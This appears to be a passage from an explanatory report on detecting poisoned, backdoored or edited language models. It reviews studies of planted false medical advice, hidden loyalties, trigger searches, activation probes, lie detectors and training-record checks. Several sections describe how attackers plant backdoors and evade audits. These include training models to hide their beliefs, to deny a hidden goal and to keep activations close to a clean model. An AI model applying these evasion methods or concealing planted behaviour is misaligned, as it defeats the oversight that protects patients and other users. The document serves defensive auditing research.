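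Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to give bad medical advice and then gave it standard medical exams. (This is not the Yang team that added a fake abstract to a medical knowledge graph.) The training examples were summaries of 1,000 hospital patients' notes, each with a harmful answer. One attack taught the model to advise against a COVID-19 vaccine. Another taught it to recommend ibuprofen, a painkiller, together with warfarin, a blood thinner, and a third taught it to order unnecessary scans and other tests. For comparison, the researchers trained matching models on the same notes with normal answers, then tried all the models on 200 new patients:

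| Bad advice | How often, clean model | How often, poisoned model | MedQA score, clean → poisoned | MedMCQA score | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine not recommended | 0.5% | 79.6% | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Dangerous drug pair | 0.5% | 60.2% | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| MRI scan recommended | 45.5% | 97.0% | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

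Six of the nine exam scores fell and three rose. The two largest drops, 3.7 points on MedMCQA and 6.5 on PubMedQA, are more than three standard errors, so they probably weren't due to chance, and the researchers slightly understate the differences by calling them negligible. But a hospital would have only the poisoned model's score. The poisoned model's 61.2% on PubMedQA would not cause alarm, because the three clean models scored from 61.6% to 67.7%.

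Judging by the published standard errors, the three exams contain about 6,500 questions in total. Even if each question covered a different pair of drugs, the exams would cover only 0.3% of the 1,999,000 pairs in the earlier example. Alber and colleagues' poisoned medical models also matched clean ones on benchmarks. *Winter Soldier* (2025) likewise reports that a backdoor planted in pretraining made no significant difference on seven common tests.

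Even a question on the right subject may not reveal whether a model has been poisoned. Before any tampering, the models that Yang and colleagues tested recommended the vaccine to between 8% and 100% of the same patients. The poisoned GPT-4o recommended it to 20.4%, a higher rate than an untouched Llama-2 70B. Without a reliable judgement of what each patient needed, an auditor couldn't tell from these rates which model had been poisoned.

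### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose an attacker has corrupted a share f of all the facts an auditor might ask about. If the auditor picks n questions at random, the chance that at least one concerns a corrupted fact is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Corrupted facts per million | Chance that 10,000 questions include one | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3 million |
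| 10 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |

If one fact in a million is false, a test of 10,000 questions will almost certainly miss it. If 100 of them are false, there is still a 37% chance that the test will miss them all.

These figures assume that the model gives the false answer every time and that the auditor recognises it as false. Even a good model might get 5% of questions wrong for ordinary reasons, or about 500 in 10,000. With 100 corrupted facts per million, the audit would find about one planted error in addition to those 500. The hospital would want to correct every mistake whatever its cause, but it couldn't tell from the mistakes whether anyone had attacked the model.

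A good guess at the target makes an audit much more likely to find the false fact. If the attacker has corrupted one drug pair out of 1,999,000, then 10,000 different pairs chosen at random have a 0.5% chance of including it. But if the auditor suspects that the attack involves drug A, perhaps because a competitor would profit or because few accurate pages cover it, 1,999 questions cover every pair that includes drug A. Even if the suspicion has only a 10% chance of being right, this audit is 20 times as likely to find the false fact, with a fifth of the questions.

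Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much an auditor's prior knowledge helps. They trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already seemed to hold extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers then tried five techniques for drawing out this behaviour using only prompts. When the auditor didn't know which politician was involved, none of 1,800 answers revealed the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When the auditor knew the politician, between 0% and 17% of answers revealed it, depending on the model and the technique. After checking the answers by hand, the researchers found no false alarms from untouched models.

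This was a planted behaviour. A false fact that needs no trigger should be easier to find, because a direct question about drugs A and B is often enough to reveal it. The main difficulty is still knowing which subject to ask about.

### When the answer depends on a trigger

Random questions are very unlikely to reveal a backdoor. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 125 trillion possible sequences, so ordinary questions will almost never contain it.

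An auditor who knows what behaviour to look for can try many possible triggers. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, along with clean ones for comparison. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to each of about 150 prompts, for a total of 3.6 million answers per model. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but only because the researchers had included it among the candidates. Three automated searches that had to build a trigger from scratch never found it, even with access to the weights. They found other strings that made the models misbehave, which could lead an auditor to report the wrong trigger.

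General tests did occasionally show signs of a backdoor. Some of the backdoored models scored unusually on truthfulness benchmarks, and many became easier to talk into harmful answers in general. Most of them had been fine-tuned on data in which 10% of examples were poisoned, so a lighter attack might leave fainter signs.

### Asking better questions

The simplest improvement is to ask the same question in several wordings and look for answers that change, which requires no list of correct answers. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword their prompts, the success rate of the fine-tuning attack fell by an average of 43 percentage points in GPT-4o and 17 in Llama-3.3 70B, so an auditor would have seen many answers change. But when the attacker's training examples also included reworded prompts, the success rate fell by only 10 points in GPT-4o and did not fall in Llama.

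False web pages would vary in wording, so this check probably works worst against the kind of poisoning that threatens the hospital's assistant. It would also produce false alarms, though the researchers don't give a rate. Clean models often change their answers when the wording changes, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*.

A tester can also ask for something that depends on the fact, such as a discharge plan for a patient on drug A who has back pain. This can expose false facts that don't show up in answers to direct questions but still affect the model's decisions. Slocum and colleagues taught one model that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

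Arguing with a model is less effective at exposing planted facts. Slocum and colleagues told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the planted fact for four turns. Most planted facts survived both tests, apart from some of the most absurd ones, and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

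One short question, whether the model had any surprising beliefs, worked unexpectedly well because the researchers' generated documents often described the false facts as surprising. An attacker could leave such words out.

Indirect questions take more work than direct ones, because the auditor has to work out how the answer would differ if the fact were false. They can also raise false alarms. When the planted facts concerned events after the models' original training data ended, even the untouched model often gave answers that fitted the false version, because the false version seemed more likely than what had really happened.

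If a false fact changed only 7% of decisions, as in one of Tian and Rizoiu's small models, an auditor would also need 42 different tasks per fact for a 95% chance of seeing at least one planted decision. Testing 1,999,000 drug pairs would take about 84 million tasks.

An auditor who can see probabilities can get more out of each direct question. Churina and colleagues measured a model's preference for the true answer over a chosen false one:

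margin = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

Suppose that before poisoning, a model gives "dangerous" a probability of 90% and "safe" 0.1%, and that afterwards it gives them 50% and 40%. The margin between them, in natural logarithms, falls from 6.8 to 0.2. The fact would still pass a direct question test, as some of Tian and Rizoiu's facts did.

Measuring the margin requires a correct answer and a plausible false one, so it suits yes-or-no questions better than questions about doses, which can be wrong in many ways. A margin can also be small just because the model saw little text about a rare drug. Churina and colleagues tracked facts they had chosen to corrupt. Their results show that the margin responds to poisoning, but they don't give a false alarm rate for an auditor who has to search for the corrupted facts. The auditor most needs the margin from a clean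 model for comparison.

### Comparing the model with its earlier version

If someone poisoned the model during fine-tuning, the version from before fine-tuning can serve as that clean model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two without asking about any particular subject. The method runs both versions on ordinary web text and records the score each gives to every possible next token. At each position it picks the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then lists those that appear most often. About 1,000 texts, with 30 positions in each, are enough.

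They tried this on a model with 70 billion parameters and 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. Other researchers had also trained the model to hide these beliefs. The list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" ranked high, for example, because one false belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The word gives the auditor a subject to ask about, though it doesn't reveal what the model has learned about chocolate. Spanish and multilingual texts produced colour words connected with another belief, so the choice of text affects the results. The researchers give no false alarm rate for this test.

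An attacker who expects such a comparison can prepare for it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour on ordinary text. That pushed the telltale words far down the *Diff Mining* list. They also trained clean control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections, among all the methods they tried, turned up in the controls as well, so the methods had detected the fine-tuning and not the backdoor. (The next section covers methods that read activations or weights.)

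A simpler approach is to give both versions the same prompts and have a language model describe how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that this revealed factual errors in a model fine-tuned to give harmful advice. In another fine-tuned model, the comparison revealed only side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers. It also showed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two releases of Google's Gemini. An auditor looking for a false claim about two drugs would have to sort through many harmless differences like this.

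All these comparisons work only if the earlier version is clean. If the model learned the false claim about drugs A and B in pretraining, the version from before fine-tuning contains it too, and both versions will give the same answer.

### Comparing it with a model from another developer

A model from a different developer might not share the error. The auditor could put the same claims to both models and investigate only those on which they disagree. This works as long as the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give the share of false claims that both models will accept:

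both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.5% of false claims fool both models, and disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's errors. With a correlation of 0.25, close to what the researchers found in the answers of 15 open models, 2.1% of false claims fool both, and disagreement exposes 57% of the better model's errors.

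In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The second model's accuracy matters more than who made it, and pairing models from different families made little difference. When the researchers read the verdicts from inside the models, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

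Other studies find stronger links between models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models with no publicly known connection that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their mistakes, so a better reference model may share more errors with the model it checks.

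An auditor can prove, without knowing the correct answers, that two models share some errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one must be true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the auditor can be sure of 6 of the shared errors.

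The other 4 look exactly like correct answers, because the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Successful poisoning produces the same pattern, in which a model says that drugs A and B are safe and denies that they are dangerous. The check is better at finding half-learned facts, such as those Davidson and colleagues changed, for which their models confirmed both the old answer and the new one.

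Agreement is least informative when both models have learned from the same false pages. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) states that a related defence requires a reference model that the same attacker hasn't compromised. An attacker who bribes someone at one company, or slips examples into its fine-tuning data, probably hasn't compromised a competitor's model, which would then be a good check. But someone who posts false claims on the public web may reach every developer that crawls it. Adding a third or fourth model wouldn't help if they had all been trained on the same pages.

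The overlap may not be complete. Graf and colleagues caution that the big developers' crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in what they collect, how often they collect it and how they filter it, so one developer may miss pages that another collects. A model trained before the false pages appeared would be a safer reference, though it would lack information about newer drugs. For drug interactions, a curated database would still be better than either model.

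### Automated auditors

Language models can now run audits themselves, choosing each question in the light of earlier answers. Three groups of researchers have tested such auditors on models with planted behaviour:

| Audit | What the auditor could use | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% | Not measured |
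| Egler and colleagues | Questions to the model and its earlier version | 1.4% | 1% |
| Egler and colleagues | The same, plus training data, safety tests and code | 56.2% | 1% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Conversation, knowing the politician and the circumstances | 40% to 50% | Up to 70% |

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten guesses was right. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the test couldn't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none.

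The auditor did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding in 83% to 87% of audits with the best tool. This is encouraging because poisoned web pages are also documents. However, each of those models had trained on 40,000 documents about a single behaviour. Slocum and colleagues found that models mention a planted fact less often when its documents are mixed with ordinary web text. A few hundred poisoned pages in a pretraining dataset would be far more diluted.

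*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) included five harmlessly fine-tuned models alongside eight attacks to measure false alarms. An auditor that could only question the model and its earlier version did hardly better than guessing, catching only 6.9% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%. Most of the attacks made a model obey harmful requests, in some cases only when a request was in code or contained a trigger, so plain questions were likely to miss them. A false fact that appears without a trigger might be easier to find. The false alarm rates are rough because each setup included only 100 audits of harmless models, so one wrong accusation changes the rate by one percentage point.

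The 70% in the last row comes from Lamerton and Roger's smallest model before they had trained it to be loyal to anyone. An auditor that knew exactly what to look for could steer even this model into conversations where it looked loyal to the politician over the user's interests. The researchers therefore repeated the audit with other politicians' names, and on most measures the trained model stood out only for the politician it had been trained to favour. A hospital could similarly ask about comparable drug pairs as well as the pair it suspects.

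As with output filters, false alarms can outnumber real detections. If 100 models in 10,000 were poisoned, Egler and colleagues' fully equipped auditor would catch 56 of them and wrongly flag 99 clean ones. With questions alone, it would catch one or two and still wrongly flag 99. The auditors in these experiments ran on models from 2025, and today's would probably ask better questions. But much of the fully equipped auditor's advantage came from access to the training data, which few buyers see. Reading that data, without asking the model anything, caught 23.1% of attacks at the same false alarm rate.

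## Looking for corrupted knowledge inside the model

An auditor who has a model's files can examine its internal computations as well as its answers. The model's internal state might contradict its answers, and a planted fact might leave a trace that can be detected without asking about that fact. Researchers have tested both ideas on models in which they had planted false facts, edits or backdoors themselves, so they knew what there was to find.

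### How a probe reads a belief

To build an internal probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, where the model has already processed the whole statement. In a large model this record is a list of several thousand numbers. The researchers then fit a small classifier to the lists:

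P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the classifier learns, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a tiny model had two activations, 2 and −1, and the classifier had learned weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5. Then w·h + b would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the probe would give the statement an 88% chance of being true. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

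The researchers then try the probe on statements about other subjects. If it still works, it detects something more general than the topics it was trained on.

People supply the labels, but the activations reflect only what the model has learned. If the training statements are facts the model has learned, the probe learns how this model represents statements it has learned as true. A good probe will therefore also output "true" for a false statement that the model has learned as true.

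### Planted facts that look true

Slocum and colleagues tested whether probes could pick out the false facts they had planted. For each fact, they first wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model used this to propose types of document, then ideas for particular documents of each type. It wrote the documents and revised each one. Slocum and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each of 24 false facts, which fell into four groups:

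| Group | Example of a planted falsehood | What it contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing, because the model's original training data ended earlier |
| Before the cutoff | A well-known golfer refused to join a new league in 2022 | News reports in the training data |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
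| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance | Basic science |

The researchers trained a standard probe on the 35th layer of each model, using 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. They then tested the probe on the real and false versions of each planted fact. A planted fact passed only if the probe labelled the false version true and the real version false. Most facts outside the egregious group passed at a high rate. Training on the documents had therefore changed how the model represented the correct fact as well as the planted one.

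However, the standard probe can't distinguish a falsehood that a model has thoroughly learned from one stated in its prompt. It made the same double mistake when the researchers left the weights unchanged and wrote a persuasive prompt stating the false fact. Models prompted in this way often stopped asserting the claim when challenged, while models trained on documents usually maintained it.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a harder test, looking for any single direction in the activations that separates planted falsehoods from real knowledge. They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to save computation. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model and added 20 facts that they hadn't planted. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. They included the planted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting recent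 training.

The probe missed all the planted facts from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. The researchers call the missed facts "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. The egregious facts, the subtle ones and the other two from before the cutoff stayed detectable.

Even those detections came from a probe whose training data included the other planted falsehoods, labelled as false. Someone auditing a poisoned model has no such list. An auditor could plant falsehoods in a copy of the model and train a probe on them, but the experiment didn't test whether such a probe would recognise falsehoods from a different source.

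The probe may also have relied on the style of the generated documents. The researchers found that it responded to features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seemed. The documents often described the false facts as surprising, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this too. However, the test covered only linear probes, and a more complex classifier might find differences that these missed.

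Whether a probe could detect the false claim about drugs A and B probably depends on how much accurate text the model had seen. If many pages had warned against the combination, the claim would resemble the subtle facts, which the probe detected. If drug B was new or the pair was rarely discussed, the claim would resemble the facts from after the cutoff, which the probe always missed. Slocum and colleagues also found that planting worked better when the untouched model already gave the false answer a higher probability. This probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in success on most of their measures. A probe therefore seems least likely to detect the falsehoods that are easiest to plant.

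### Other marks that training leaves

A different way of reading activations gave a similar result. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates the activations in a model's middle layers into the words they make more likely in the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" came up while models based on Qwen3-8B processed text that asserted a false fact. In the original model these words came up often. Models that had been through document training on one false fact still showed them for other false facts, but not for the one they had learned. (Models that rejected a false fact wouldn't write such text themselves, so the researchers gave them text from a model that accepted it.)

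The lens detects signs of doubt, so it can't help when the model has none. An auditor could instead look for signs that someone has trained the model on a particular subject. Slocum and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model and its original version on 2,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their activations. When they translated that difference into words, many of the words concerned the planted fact, even though the web text had nothing to do with it. An auditor using this method wouldn't need to guess the subject in advance.

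Like the comparisons of answers in the previous section, this one needs a clean earlier version of the model. The mark also faded when the researchers used 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 and mixed in more ordinary text, although the model still treated the fact as true. A few thousand false pages among hundreds of millions would probably leave a much fainter mark.

### Lie detectors and sincere mistakes

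Lie detectors for language models look for a conflict between a model's statements and its beliefs. If the hospital's assistant has learned that drugs A and B are safe together, telling a doctor so matches its belief, and there is no conflict to detect.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", which they define as statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: clear evidence for it in the conversation, the model expressing it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and good performance on training data that required learning it. By the last criterion, the poisoned assistant believes that the drugs are safe together, so saying this is not a knowing falsehood. Warning the doctor that they are dangerous together would be one, even though the warning is true, because the model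 believes it to be false.

The probes were trained on 163,016 conversations, most of which contained enough information to show whether the final statement was a lie. Their performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing would give 50%. When AI agents were working on a hidden task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% at distinguishing the steps that served that task from the honest ones.

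The probes also did well on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. AUROC was at least 98% for every model but the smallest, though the test included only answers that a judge model had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. These models had probably learned accurate accounts of the same events in pretraining, which would explain why the probes could detect a conflict between what the models had learned and what they answered. Probes might detect a poisoned model in the same way if it had learned the truth well and later training had taught it only to say something else. False pages about a rarely discussed drug combination are less likely to produce such a conflict.

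A further experiment suggests that a model's beliefs can depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with users on a free plan. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. They suggest that the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal when talking to free users. A probe could miss a backdoor for the same reason if the auditor ran it without the trigger.

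Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their probes "can only be as accurate as the model's own belief". In their main experiments, they planted hidden goals in models, not false facts about the world.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a method that investigators use on suspects. The investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto's version gives the model a question with several answers and reads the activations at the end of each answer. It scores how closely they resemble the activations for correct answers to questions the model is known to answer correctly. It then compares the highest score with the score of the answer the model gave:

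D = (highest score among the answers) − (score of the answer given)

Suppose a model has learned that drugs A and B are dangerous together but is hiding this. "Dangerous" might score 1.4 and "safe" 0.2. If the model answers "safe", D is 1.2, which suggests that it is concealing something. In the poisoned assistant, "safe" would score 1.4 and "dangerous" 0.2, the assistant would answer "safe", and D would be zero.

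Dingeto tested eight models instructed to hide the right answer. With four answers to choose from, the method recovered the hidden one 70% to 87% of the time. For two models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities, the rates were 93% and 90%. On questions whose answers the models hadn't learned, accuracy was between 28% and 40%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Dingeto would count a poisoned fact as unknown, because a question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly when nothing prompts it to hide the answer. The method also can't distinguish a fact that someone has removed from one the model never learned, and a model can be trained to evade it.

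The detector that computes D uses the model's checkpoint from before the suspected tampering, which might help with a fact poisoned in fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues found that retrained models would confirm both an old answer and a new one, so the original answer might still score highly in a lightly poisoned model. Dingeto didn't test any poisoned models, so this is a guess.

### Detecting edited facts

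An attacker who can change a model's weights doesn't need to poison any training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a scenario in which an attacker downloads a public medical model, edits a few facts and uploads it again for hospitals to use. The 2024 experiment described earlier changed 1.1% of a model's weights, all in one component of one layer, without harming its other abilities. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam into Llama-3 8B, and 36.0% of its answers changed. They concluded that such attacks are hard to detect, but they looked only at the model's outputs.

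Inside the model, some edits are conspicuous. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained a classifier on the activations in the last layer and the probabilities of the 1,000 likeliest next tokens. The models were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The classifier learned from just 126 facts, half of them edited. Its F1 score varied with the editing method and the set of facts. A classifier that guessed would score about 50%:

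| Editing method | How it changes the weights | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Rewrites one fact in a middle layer | 90.7% to 98.0% |
| MEMIT | Rewrites many facts at once across several layers | 74.2% to 88.7% |
| MEND | Uses a second network to calculate the change | 53.6% to 81.4% |
| MALMEN | Uses a second network to calculate changes for many facts | 62.0% to 76.0% |

Edits made with ROME are the easiest to detect because they make the model unusually confident. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers in their test an average probability of 4.5% before editing, and gave the false answers 87% after editing with ROME.

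The auditor is assumed to know which editing method the attacker used, but doesn't need a list of the edited facts, because the auditor can make edits in another copy of the same base model and train the classifier on those. In one such test, the F1 score was 95% on an instruction-tuned version of GPT-2 XL, compared with 96.6% on the original. Detection was much less reliable when the attacker had used MALMEN on a different kind of fact from those in the classifier's training data. In one case the score fell to 6.8%.

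False alarms would overwhelm a search for a single edit. At its best, the classifier caught 97.4% of edited facts with a precision of 98.6%. Half of the facts in the test set appear to have been edited. If so, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At that rate, it would produce about 28,000 false alarms on the 1,999,000 drug pairs in the earlier example. It would also flag a developer's legitimate correction, because it detects whether a fact was edited, not whether it is false.

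Holmov and colleagues found a way to undo edits without knowing which facts had changed. In three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they looked for weights that many different edits depend on. Removing 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer made the models favour the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits not used in the search. The original facts must therefore still have been in the models. ROME and MEMIT had suppressed them by making later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal.

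An auditor could use this to list suspect answers, which are the ones that change when those weights are removed. But it works only for edits made with ROME and MEMIT, and the auditor has to know which layer the attacker edited. It also requires the correct fact to still be in the model, which it won't be if the model learned about drugs A and B only from false pages.

Neither method is designed for facts learned in training. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves facts added by fine-tuning to future work. A false web page changes the weights through the same process as a true one, so there may be no unusual signature to detect. Slocum and colleagues also found that direct edits produced much shallower beliefs than training on documents did.

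### Scanning for backdoors

Several new methods search a model for a backdoor's trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. The scanner tries to make the model reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers by how they affect the model's output and attention.

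When the backdoor always produced the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out frequent false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13. In a further test, the backdoor made six models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. The scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of the six.

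The scanner assumes that the attacker used a fixed trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that it doesn't extend to triggers that can appear anywhere in a prompt. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to anything that merely resembles the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. They tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the search through candidate triggers described in the previous section, the real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. In some of the others, so many random words caused the bad behaviour that the trigger didn't stand out. One model's safety classifier gave the wrong label with 97% of the random candidates.

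The researchers found an internal measurement that helps separate real triggers from these accidental ones. It measures how a small change in the input affects the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. A real trigger lowers this value because it makes the model bypass its usual mechanism for refusing. When the researchers kept only the candidates that lowered it to at most 80% of normal, they eliminated most of the accidental triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. The auditor still needs a list of candidates that includes the trigger.

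Finding the general subject of a trigger may be easier than finding its exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model with a backdoor whose trigger referred to the model being deployed. The method's highest-ranked prompts were all about deployment, although none set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was two lines from Shakespeare, and the method pointed to role-play in archaic language. An auditor could then investigate the subjects the method identifies by hand.

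Other tools become useful once the trigger is known or present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features didn't necessarily control the switch. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that linear probes can detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, even when the probes' training examples are unrelated to the trigger. A hospital could run such a probe while the assistant is in use, but the probe wouldn't reveal the backdoor to an auditor who never enters the trigger.

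An attacker can also try to hide a backdoor from these tools. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to keep their activations on ordinary prompts close to those of the clean model. In the models that still worked after this training, a backdoor that made answers strongly negative succeeded on about 68% of prompts with the trigger and 3% without it. A backdoor meant to stop models refusing harmful requests mostly failed, and the training severely damaged the 8-billion-parameter models. The researchers tested whether hidden backdoors could work, but didn't report whether detectors would miss them.

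These scanners do little to detect a false belief that needs no trigger, because there is no special string to recover. The closest case in Hughes and colleagues' experiments was a model trained to be negative about one famous person whenever that person came up. The strongest version of this attack on each of six models worked between 55% and 100% of the time. The researchers call it the stealthiest attack they tested, because a search through possible triggers won't reveal it and the auditor has to suspect that person already. A false claim about drug A is hard to find for the same reasons.

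### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may find many of the backdoors that current ones miss, but some backdoors cannot be found by any practical scanner if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier, such as one that decides who gets a loan. The company delivers a model that works normally, but it keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any rejected application so that the model approves it.

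One result shows that a customer who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has no efficient way to distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly, or to find even a single input on which the two differ. The result applies very broadly, but it doesn't rule out detection by someone who can read the model's files.

Another result shows that no efficient test can find the backdoor, even if the customer has the complete model and the training data. This proof applies only to certain simple learning methods in which part of the network consists of random numbers that training never changes. It doesn't cover the large language models that a hospital would use, but it does show that access to the weights doesn't, in general, guarantee that a backdoor can be found.

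Like the theoretical limits on output filters, these results depend on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. They also assume an attacker who trains the model and designs the backdoor to be hidden. Someone who can only publish false web pages has no control over how the developer trains the model. The backdoors that Microsoft's scanner found came from poisoned training examples, so its success doesn't conflict with the proofs.

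The proofs don't imply that ordinary false facts are undetectable. An undetectable backdoor must leave the model's answers unchanged on every input that a tester could find without the key. But a model that has wrongly learned that drugs A and B are safe together gives a wrong answer to any doctor who asks about them, so a tester can expose the error without a key by asking directly.

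## Proving what a model was trained on

An auditor who can't find a false belief by questioning a model or examining its weights can turn to the training record. If the record is complete, the auditor could search the data for false claims about drugs A and B. But a developer could leave something out, so the auditor also has to check that the record matches the actual training.

### Re-running parts of the training

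*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for a company to prove that it trained a model that someone else has stolen. During training, the company saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records which examples it used between them. A judge can then repeat the training for a few intervals and check whether each checkpoint leads to the next. A thief has only the final weights, and the researchers calculated that working backwards from them would take at least as much computation as the original training. Others later found ways to fake these records.

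A dishonest developer is harder to catch than a thief, because the developer has a real training history to alter and may be willing to spend a lot on disguising it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the method to this problem:

1. The developer computes a hash of every training document, joins the hashes to a random number and hashes the result. This produces a number called the seed.
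2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one character in one document would change both completely, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same run.
3. The developer trains the model and saves the checkpoints.
4. The verifier receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and recalculates the seed.
5. The verifier runs a quick test on every interval, then repeats the training for any that look suspicious and for a few chosen at random. Small hardware differences mean that the weights never match exactly, so the verifier allows a tolerance.

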